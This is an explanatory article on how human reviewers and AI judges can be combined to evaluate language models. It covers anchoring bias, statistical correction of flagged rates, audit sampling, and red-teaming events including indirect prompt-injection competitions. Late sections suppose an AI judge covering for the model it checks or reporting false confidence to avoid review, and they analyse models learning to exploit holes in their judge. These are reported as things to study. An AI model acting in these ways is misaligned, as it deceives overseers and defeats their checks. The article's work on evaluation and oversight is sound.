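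Having the reviewer decide before seeing the AI judge's verdict is useful even if it doesn't improve the final verdict. If the software saves the reviewer's first answer, the developer has two verdicts on each case, and the AI hasn't influenced the human one. The developer can then measure the opportunity, or flag every output that either the reviewer or the AI flags. Review is slower, though, because the reviewer has to judge every case in full. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, so reviewers may try to get around them.

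*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes splitting the evaluation of long answers between an expert and an AI. The expert reads some outputs and marks the facts that a good answer must contain or avoid. The AI rewrites each fact as a question and checks every output for that fact. Dietz argues that people who have to give a long answer a single score without any help get tired and change their standards along the way. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz gives no measurements of whether it catches more failures.

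### When approved suggestions become the answer key

Anchoring does more harm when developers use the resulting human labels to test the AI. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this in a controlled study of 410 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, which they presented at an Association for Computational Linguistics conference. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, using 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without AI suggestions, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

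The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and changed the labels they chose. Without suggestions, the human majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both tests, so the whole increase came from the difference in the human labels.

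People moved towards whichever model's suggestions they saw. The researchers repeated the test with Llama, a model from Meta, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions. The themes are subjective, so GPT-4 might have drawn people's attention to valid labels they had missed. But that alone would not easily explain why people moved towards both models, because the two models' labels matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62.

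The same thing could happen when a developer tests an AI judge. In the earlier example, the judge catches 80 of 100 vulnerabilities and raises 45 false alarms. Suppose the people who write the reference labels see its verdicts first, and wrongly agree with it on 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities it missed and on 25 of its false alarms. Their labels now contain 113 vulnerabilities, and the judge has flagged 105 of them. Its measured recall rises from 80% to 93% and its precision from 64% to 84%, although it still misses the same 20 vulnerabilities.

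## What a sample of human reviews can establish

An audit sample lets a developer estimate how often the model fails, without changing the AI judge's verdicts. Reviewers label a random selection of outputs without seeing those verdicts. If they read 200 of 10,000 outputs, any failures that the judge missed among the other 9,800 still go undetected, but the developer can better estimate how many there are.

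### Correcting the flagged rate

The share of outputs that an AI judge flags usually differs from the share that are vulnerable, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Let θ be the true rate of vulnerabilities, r the judge's recall and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound outputs it flags. Then

flagged rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ) = f + (r − f) × θ

Solving for θ gives

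true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The judge in the earlier example flags 12.5% of outputs, with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so the true failure rate is (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%.

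Without correction, this judge's flagged rate is too high when fewer than 20% of outputs are vulnerable and too low when more are. The flagged rate also understates improvement. If the developer cut the true rate from 10% to 2%, the flagged rate would fall only from 12.5% to 6.5%, and three quarters of the remaining flags would be false alarms.

The correction works badly when recall and the false-alarm rate are close together. For a judge with 30% recall and 20% false alarms, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

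### How uncertain the answer is

In practice, the developer can only estimate recall and the false-alarm rate. Suppose reviewers label 200 random outputs and find 20 vulnerable ones. The AI judge flagged 16 of these, along with 9 of the 180 sound outputs. Recall is then 80% and the false-alarm rate 5%, as before, but the recall estimate rests on only 20 outputs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Putting those two values into the formula gives true rates of 14.0% and 8.6%.

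The false-alarm rate adds even more uncertainty, because it applies to the 90% of outputs that are sound. Its interval runs from 2.7% to 9.2%, and across that range the estimated true failure rate falls from 12.7% to 4.7%.

Lee and colleagues combine these sources of error in one formula. Adapted to vulnerabilities, and assuming that the AI has judged so many outputs that the flagged rate is practically certain, it is

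variance = [θ² × r(1 − r) / V + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) / S] / (r − f)²

where V and S are the numbers of vulnerable and sound outputs that people labelled. In the example, the answer is 10%, give or take 4.5 points.

The developer could also ignore the AI judge and count the vulnerable outputs that the human reviewers found. Finding 20 in 200 gives an estimate of 10%, plus or minus 4.2 points. This is slightly more precise than the correction, even though the correction had unlimited AI verdicts. The correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, and discards the information they contain about how common vulnerabilities are.

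Counting human labels alone is often more precise than using them to correct an AI judge. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Lee and colleagues found this for all seven AI judges they tested. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was a good enough judge for the correction to be more precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Even under favourable assumptions, the correction needed fewer human labels than counting for only 6 of the 56 pairings, and for none on a similar test with images.

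A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to which method will be better. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as counting. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, correctly, and correcting its verdicts would take about 31% fewer human labels than counting.

When labels are scarce, a developer can also limit the judge's recall and false-alarm rate to plausible ranges. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive these ranges from the labelled cases and then estimate the failure rate and both of the judge's rates together. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. It lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence.

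### Reusing old labels

Unlike counting, the correction doesn't require the labelled cases to contain the same share of vulnerabilities as the new outputs. So a developer can label a set once and keep using it as the model's failure rate changes, provided the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

That condition often fails when the model changes, as the jailbreak tests showed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from MMLU-Pro's biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the AI judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a shared set of labels increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

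The judge was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers it accepted was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Fiedler recommends measuring this gap separately for each model before sharing labels between them. A small difference between the gaps doesn't make sharing safe. On the maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference between their gaps could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still wrongly showed Gemma clearly behind.

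### How many outputs people need to label

The usual formula for estimating a share p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Estimating a recall of 80% to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246, vulnerable outputs. Sound outputs don't count towards this number, because recall is the share of vulnerable outputs that are detected. If one output in ten is vulnerable, reviewers need to read about 2,460 random outputs to find 246 vulnerable ones. At 25 outputs an hour, the rate of DeepMind's fact-checkers, this takes about 98 hours. If one output in a hundred is vulnerable, it takes ten times as long. Accepting a margin of 10 points cuts the work to a quarter.

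Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers failures as rare as a few in 100,000. In most of its tests, labelling about 1,000 random outputs would not turn up a single failure. Finding no failures in a sample of that size shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, since the 95% upper limit after n outputs without a failure is roughly 3/n. The researchers instead made failures more common, labelled 1,024 of the resulting outputs and reweighted them to estimate the original rate. The estimates were mostly close to direct counts, but some were far too low because the resulting outputs contained few of the original model's failures.

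### Why reviewers must also read what the judge passed

Having people label only the flagged outputs measures precision but not recall. It does make vulnerabilities easier to find, since 64% of flagged outputs in the running example are vulnerable, compared with 2.3% of the rest.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) used a sample of human reviews to correct an estimate of how often "skills", add-ons that give AI agents new abilities, are risky in combination. Automated rules flagged 22.25% of skill pairs as risky. People checked 200 of the flags and confirmed only about one in five, which lowered the estimate to at most 6.78%. Because they checked only flagged pairs, they couldn't have found risky pairs that the rules missed.

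Labelling a few unflagged cases as well can still mislead a developer who ignores how the sample was chosen. A medical paper, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

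Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and a tenth of those with normal scans. If the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so recall is 57%.

Even the corrected figure depends heavily on the five cancers found after normal scans. The estimate would be 77% if doctors had found two and 45% if they had found eight. An audit with only a handful of the AI judge's misses has the same problem.

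### Reviewing more of the uncertain cases

Reviewers can label some groups of outputs more heavily than others, as long as the developer weights each group by its real size:

estimated rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all outputs × vulnerable share of its labelled sample)

The estimate is most precise when each group's share of the reviews is proportional to its size multiplied by √(v(1 − v)), where v is the share of the group that is vulnerable. In the running example, 63 of the 200 reviews (31%) go to flagged outputs, which make up only 12.5% of all outputs, and the other 137 go to outputs that the judge passed. The margin of error falls from 4.2 points with simple counting to about 2.6.

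Developers can also group outputs by confidence, even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated. Choi and colleagues tested this by simulating audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, using the model's own stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points when each group's share of the labels matched its share of the answers, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because small groups got too many labels and large groups too few.

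*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) sets each case's chance of review in proportion to the AI's uncertainty. It then weights each reviewed case by 1 divided by that chance. A confident verdict might have a 1% chance of review, so if reviewers find that it was a miss, it counts as 100 misses. When an AI judge is often confidently wrong, a few such cases can change the estimate a lot. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reduces this risk by mixing in uniform random sampling, and uses more of it when the uncertainty scores predict errors poorly.

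### AI verdicts on everything, human verdicts on a sample

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, sets out a design that uses both the AI's verdicts and what the human labels reveal about the failure rate. In the first stage, the AI judges all N outputs. In the second, people rate a random subsample, in which each output has a known chance π of selection. The estimate is

estimated rate = (1/N) × [sum of AI predictions for all outputs + sum over reviewed outputs of (human verdict − AI prediction) / π]

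Suppose the AI judge flags 1,250 of 10,000 outputs, and people review a random sample of 200 of the 10,000, so π is 0.02. The AI's prediction is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, so the first sum is 1,250. In the sample, people find 4 vulnerabilities that the AI missed and 9 false alarms, a net correction of −5. Each reviewed output represents 50 outputs, so the second sum is −250. Adding the two sums gives an estimate of 1,000 vulnerable outputs, or 10%.

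Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it remains valid if either the predictions or the chances of selection are correct. The developer sets the chances of selection, so a bad AI judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With raw verdicts as predictions, the margin of error in the example is about 3.5 points. It falls to about 3 if the developer replaces each verdict with the chance that the output is vulnerable, which is 64% for flagged outputs and 2.3% for the rest. With the same 200 reviews, that estimate is more precise than counting or the error-correction formula.

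Kim also calculates how many human reviews the design needs. Let n* be the number required without an AI judge, n the number required with one, and R² the share of the variation in human verdicts that the AI's predictions account for. Kim's formula can be rearranged as

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

If a study would need 200 human reviews without an AI judge (n* = 200) and R² is 0.70, it needs only 65 when the AI judges 2,000 outputs. Each additional AI verdict reduces that number by less, and it can never fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. With a weak judge, extra AI verdicts make little difference. If R² is 0.1 and n* is 100, doubling the AI verdicts from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human reviews needed from 95 to 92.

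An accurate judge can have a low R² when vulnerabilities are rare. The judge in the running example is right on 93.5% of outputs, but its R² is about 0.46, so it can save at most 46% of the reviews. If only 1% of outputs were vulnerable, the same judge would be right on about 95% of all outputs, but its R² would be about 0.10, so the developer would still need at least 90% of the reviews.

Kim finds that reviewing more of the cases where the AI predicts human ratings poorly usually saves little. The saving was up to 12.9% when the AI's predictions had an R² of 0.8 for one kind of output and 0.1 for another, and barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. But in one example, a bad allocation needed 195 human reviews to reach the same precision that the best allocation reached with 94.

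The main practical difficulty is estimating R² from a pilot study. If the pilot suggests 0.70 but the real value is 0.50, the 65 reviews are equivalent to only about 126 ordinary ones instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of R². The design also treats human ratings as correct, so it can't remove reviewers' errors.

### Guaranteeing a rate of agreement

A labelled sample can also show which of the AI's verdicts a developer can accept without human review. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses one to set a confidence threshold for AI judges that choose the better of two answers. The method resembles Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for selective prediction, but its target is a rate of agreement with people, who label a few hundred cases (usually 500 in these experiments). The program starts from the highest threshold and lowers it step by step,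 rather than halving the search range. It keeps the last value before the upper limit on the AI's true rate of disagreement with people exceeds what the target allows. On new cases, if a judge's confidence is below the threshold, the case goes to a stronger AI judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the case gets no verdict.

Suppose the target is 80% agreement, with an accepted 10% chance of missing it. If the AI disagrees with people on 30 of the 200 cases above a threshold, the upper limit on its disagreement rate is about 19%, so the program can try a lower threshold. If it disagrees on 36 of 200, the observed rate is 18%, but the upper limit is about 22%. That exceeds the 20% allowed, so the program stops and uses the previous threshold.

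When the researchers used the observed rate without this margin for chance, GPT-4 missed a 90% target in about half of 1,000 trials on summaries. The full procedure met the target in 90.8% of trials but gave verdicts on only 55.7% of cases.

To get confidence scores, the researchers showed the judge several sets of example preferences, had it judge the case once with each set, and averaged the results. This raised GPT-4's AUROC on one dataset from 0.64 to 0.72. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of cases when it judged all of them. The procedure met an 80% agreement target while giving verdicts on 79.1% of cases, and cheaper models gave 88.1% of those verdicts.

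The guarantee covers overall agreement, which, like accuracy, is a poor measure of recall when vulnerabilities are rare. To guarantee recall, a developer would have to measure separately how often the AI misses vulnerable cases, which again requires enough of those cases.

Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, this one can fail when the new cases differ from the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild difference by labelling answers from one group of models and judging answers from another. The procedure still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but covered somewhat fewer cases. A new type of attack is a bigger change, and if the judge confidently passes the outputs it produces, a threshold set on older attacks won't catch them. The developer then needs fresh labels. Changing the judge's model or prompt also invalidates the threshold.

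Human reviewers won't always settle the cases an AI judge leaves undecided. In a sample from Chatbot Arena, an average of 81.5% of reviewers sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases the AI judged.

### How many people should label each output?

When reviewers disagree, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling more outputs and getting more opinions on each. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice using real data on questions such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe. They compared two models, one of which they had made slightly worse, and looked for the cheapest combination of outputs and opinions per output that reliably showed the difference.

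About 1,000 ratings were enough on every dataset for at least one way of scoring the models, and the combination of items and raters that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. But the best combination depended on the scoring method. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, recommends more items for matching the majority verdict and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. The usual one to five raters per item often served neither purpose well.

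These simulations treated every rating as independent, but one person usually rates many items, so a strict reviewer can shift the results on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* and found that more ratings were needed. Comparing models by accuracy on the toxicity data took 2,500 ratings instead of 500, still with one person per comment. On the chatbot-safety data, detecting a model with 30% of its responses randomly altered took 5,000 ratings, with 40 people per conversation. With 20% altered, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough.

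For a yes-or-no audit, it is often sensible to start with one reviewer per output and split the outputs among many reviewers. The exception is when vulnerabilities are so rare that reviewers' false alarms outnumber them. If 1% of outputs are vulnerable and reviewers catch them all but wrongly flag 2% of the sound ones, the audit will report a failure rate of about 3%. Two more people could check each of the roughly 30 outputs flagged per 1,000. This would add about 60 ratings and remove many of the false alarms.

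## Human reviewers in working evaluation programmes, and the dispute over keeping them

Academic studies use human reviewers less often than working developers seem to. *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations of LLM Agents* (2024) found that 118 of 134 academic studies (88%) used only automatic evaluation, while 12 combined it with human evaluation. Among 27 reports and articles from outside academic publishing, 12 used only automatic evaluation, 12 combined it with human evaluation and 3 relied mainly on human evaluation. The second sample is small, and "automatic" includes simple computed scores as well as AI judges. NAAIMES (2026), a more recent guide from an international network of AI institutes, describes automatic grading as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI.

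Organisers' own accounts are useful for learning how much work human grading takes and which cases reviewers find hard, but much less so for estimating how many more failures people catch than an AI judge would. That estimate requires an AI judge's verdicts on the same cases and reference labels from a third source, which working programmes have little reason to collect.

### Two hundred reports judged by hand

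Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. At Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people red-teamed OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports, and human judges assessed every one. The organisers' account, *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), compares each assessment to a small peer review. The judges asked whether the reported flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted OLMo's documentation.

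According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, the judges worked nonstop through the weekend. To save time, they checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. They returned most reports to their writers after the quick check, usually because the reports showed one successful prompt for a known weakness instead of a systematic flaw.

The judges also changed their standard during the first day. They began paying $50 for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then sent in so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them. Whether a report succeeded therefore depended partly on when it arrived, so using these verdicts as reference labels would mix several standards.

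Some cases were hard because the judges lacked information or had no agreed standard. An answer could be harmful or harmless depending on why the user wanted it, and some depictions of religious figures are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. Other cases needed expertise, such as deciding whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance. A second generalist's opinion would not have helped much with any of these.

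The judges also learned things that are not reflected in a count of correct verdicts. While processing reports, they found that OLMo's safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse and let it answer again, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and the organisers changed the documentation to exclude that use. An AI judge might have caught the false advice, but the organisers still had to decide whether OLMo should give legal advice.

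McGregor and colleagues found the event's automated scoring tools "more confusing than useful". They were judging the tools of 2024, and the event included no test of them against the human judges. The event's software recorded every prompt and output, so researchers could still run a current AI judge on the same reports. They would need new experts to settle any disagreements between the AI judge and the human judges.

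### What Microsoft and Scale left to people

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, too many to test entirely by hand. It built PyRIT, an open-source program that generates attacks and can use a language model to score the responses. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that AI judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. In several operations, the team brought in subject experts because neither its own staff nor a language model could assess the risk.

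Other failures appear only across many outputs. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team ran each prompt 50 times, including one about a secretary and a boss, and labelled the people's genders by hand. A single picture of a female secretary is not a failure, so a judge that checks one image at a time would miss the bias. The team also studies how chatbots respond to users in distress, with help from experts in psychology and medicine. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that reviewers may see a lot of disturbing material and need support and permission to stop, which hourly rates don't account for.

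Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data, tested a rule for deciding what to automate. Slack, Wang and colleagues, in *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 as the judge, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still instructive. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers ten times, five times in each order, because AI judges tend to favour an answer for its position. The researchers then calculated

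entropy = −sum of (r × log r)

where r is the share of votes for each result (the first answer, the second or neither). Entropy is zero when all ten votes agree. They recommend accepting the AI's verdict when entropy is below 0.3 and sending the other pairs to people. With natural logarithms, even a nine-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.33, so in practice the rule automates only unanimous verdicts.

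The hardest test compared GPT-4's answers with versions that people had rewritten. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on about 65% of all 900 pairs, and on about 78% of the roughly 300 pairs below the threshold. The hybrid reached about 90% agreement using about 65% of the annotation time. Most of the rise from 65% to 90% probably comes from the scoring. If human verdicts on two thirds of the pairs count as correct, and GPT-4 is right on 78% of the rest, the total is 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.78, or about 93%. The experiment therefore measures how much labelling a developer can save, but provides little evidence of how much reviewers improve on the AI.

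Some of GPT-4's low-entropy verdicts were also wrong. When two weaker models answered a question about the symptoms of starvation, one refused and the other tried to help. GPT-4 tended to prefer such refusals, while people preferred attempts to help. It also confidently approved false statements about events after its training. Under Scale's rule, no person would have reviewed these verdicts.

In a separate test, Scale asked people to get malware-related content out of GPT-4. Generalist red-teamers reported success in 80% of their attempts, compared with 46% for security experts working without example attacks. But the attackers rated their own success and flagged 59% of the generalists' successful conversations as needing an expert to assess the harm fully. Some of those successes may have been code that looked dangerous but didn't work. The experts rated their successful attacks as more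 harmful than the generalists rated theirs.

### Competitions with an AI judge and human appeals

In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), AI systems gave the first verdict on each attempt, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute were available for appeals. More than 62,000 attempts counted as successful. The paper's description of the judging doesn't include how many people appealed or how often the experts overturned the AI's verdict.

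An overturn rate would be hard to interpret anyway. Participants won prizes for successful attacks, so they had a reason to appeal when the AI judge wrongly rejected an attack but not when it wrongly accepted one. Appeals can therefore correct an AI judge's misses while leaving most of its false alarms uncorrected. People also tend to appeal their strongest cases, so the overturn rate could be far higher than the judge's error rate on all rejected attacks. The organisers later used a stricter AI judge to filter the successful attacks before turning some of them into a benchmark.

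A later Gray Swan competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reduced the need for judgement. It tested attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or web page. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read. In most of these, a language model also scored the agent's final message on whether it concealed the attack. The organisers based the passing score on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. Participants did some of the screening themselves, since they saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack. They submitted about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts, and the automated judges accepted 8,648.

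An audit sample gives a clearer picture than appeals because the researchers choose the cases. *WeClawArena* (2026), a security test for agents that work on behalf of different users, used an AI judge to grade everything and two experts to label 200 attack cases. Agreement with the experts' consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.65 for GPT-5.2 and 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7. At these levels, a developer should expect a fair number of disputed verdicts. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google now recommends auditing AI judges too. In its guidance, Google warns that they can miss unsafe outputs, favour long answers and give higher scores to related models.

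### Four arguments for keeping people

Jain begins the case for human reviewers with their skills, arguing that people and AI make different kinds of errors, so a good combination should beat either one. Xu and colleagues make the same argument but concede that unaided human oversight is hard to scale and often less accurate than AI. This argument is the best tested of the four. The October 2026 study confirmed that people can correct many AI errors, but its routers couldn't reliably find those errors. Shi and colleagues still think a combination that beats both is feasible, and want developers to measure success by how much it improves on the better single judge.

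A second argument is that keeping AI aligned with human values requires human oversight, as Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued in discussing the DeepMind experiments. Experiments can't settle that, but researchers can test how well a particular reviewer represents someone else's values. Early evidence suggests that lay reviewers do this poorly, since they were less accurate than the AI at predicting which reply another user had preferred. A developer who accepts the argument could also still use an AI judge, by having people write the standard and the AI apply it.

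The third argument is that AI judges may not deserve trust. A judge built on the same kind of model as the system it checks could share its blind spots or deliberately cover for it. Jain and co-founder Joshua Jacob argue that trusted people add a layer of defence whose failures are uncorrelated with the AI's. That claim is too strong for ordinary mistakes, because people and AI often erred on the same items in the October 2026 study. None of Jain's three studies tested a judge that was trying to deceive its developers. Routing by confidence would be a weak defence against such a judge, because it could report high confidence in a verdict to keep people from checking it.

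Jain told Bloomberg that involving people from the start of training makes a model less likely to learn to exploit "holes" in its judge. A model that finds such a hole during training is rewarded for using it. None of the experiments on hybrid judges has tested whether human involvement prevents this. To find out, researchers would need to train similar models, some with an AI judge and some with a hybrid judge, and compare how often each model exploits its judge.

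The effect of human review would depend on what people see and what the developer does with their verdicts. Suppose a trick always gets past the AI judge, and people review a random 2% of training outputs and catch the trick in 60% of the cases they see. The trick then fails only 1.2% of the time. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the trick averages 0.988, while an honest approach that passes 90% of the time averages 0.9, so the model would still learn the trick. Human review would help much more if the developer used the few cases it caught to repair the AI judge. If people saw only the cases where the AI judge was unsure, they might never see the trick.

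### Sampura Research's plans

Jain left DeepMind in May 2026 and started Sampura Research, a London nonprofit, to develop hybrid judges. Deccan Chronicle called the project a riposte to companies that use AI to oversee AI. Sampura's job advert for a *Founding Member of Technical Staff* lists $11 million in funding from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, with $7 million for the first year and another $4 million pledged. The team of fewer than ten has a budget of about $1 million a quarter for computing and human data.

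In the first six months, the team plans to develop better judges by collecting and creating test cases, trying methods such as learning to defer and human assistance, and building its own platform for human ratings. A public leaderboard will compare hybrid judges with AI judges and human reviewers, which would supply the AI-only results that field reports lack. Later, the founders want AI companies to use the judges in training, testing and monitoring, possibly after trials with outside evaluators. They also plan a product that lets ordinary people report when an agent is going wrong.

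The choice of test cases will affect how useful the leaderboard is. Manifund's *Human AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm* describes an earlier project's plan to collect tasks on which people and AI each score below 70%. A gain on such hard tasks, like a gain on those in the October 2026 study, would overstate the gain on a developer's ordinary work.

### Objections

The DeepMind experiments discouraged some of Jain's former colleagues because the gain over the AI judge alone was small, between 1.6 and 3.6 percentage points in the main results. Jain thought there was much more to explore, but colleagues disagreed, and Jain left the team. Both views were reasonable, since a small gain from a first attempt may mean either that better methods remain to be found or that there is little to gain.

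The sceptics' case gets stronger as AI judges improve. If an AI judge's accuracy rises from 88% to 98%, the most that reviewers can add falls from 12 percentage points to 2, and there are more correct verdicts that they could wrongly overturn. The founders predict that people will have strengths that complement those of AI judges for many years.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) proposes that experts prepare evaluation material for AI systems to reuse, instead of repeatedly reviewing outputs themselves. This saves labour, but experts won't notice failures that their material doesn't cover unless someone also reads outputs. In *Nina Panickssery's Shortform*, a series of Alignment Forum posts, Panickssery expects continuing demand for human experts in oversight, auditing and accountability. Accountability is a separate reason to keep people, because an organisation may want a person to answer for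 a decision even if an AI judge is more accurate.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects to the industry's reliance on general benchmarks. She compares AI with medicine, where researchers test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient, and regulators don't approve it as safe for everything. The results so far support this objection. Lay reviewers beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 at spotting unsafe robot plans but did far worse on bias and fairness, so a single average score would mislead a developer working on either task.

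Sampura's announcement set out a plan to improve judges by steadily raising their test scores. Readers also worried that a team could raise a score by exploiting faults in the test, just as a model can exploit a judge. Chance can raise scores too. Suppose 50 judges each have a true accuracy of 90% and take a test of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the top scorer will appear about 2 points better than average through luck alone, which is more than DeepMind's first gain from routing. Using test cases that developers haven't seen would remove much of this advantage, but people would have to keep labelling new ones.

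Fresh cases don't help when people disagree about the right answer. One reader pointed out that reasonable people could reach different verdicts on cultural bias, unsafe interactions with children and dependence on AI companions. A leaderboard could score judges against the majority view, but a high score would then mean agreement with it. The founders acknowledge that even a perfect judge can apply a faulty or incomplete standard, and they plan to work on the standards later. The same reader questioned whether the project would favour safety, since better judges can also help developers train more capable models.

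Jain and Jacob accept that AI may be the best judge of AI, but they want to test what people can contribute before ruling out human reviewers. Jain also personally feels that humans should have some oversight of how AI develops, however accurate AI judges become.
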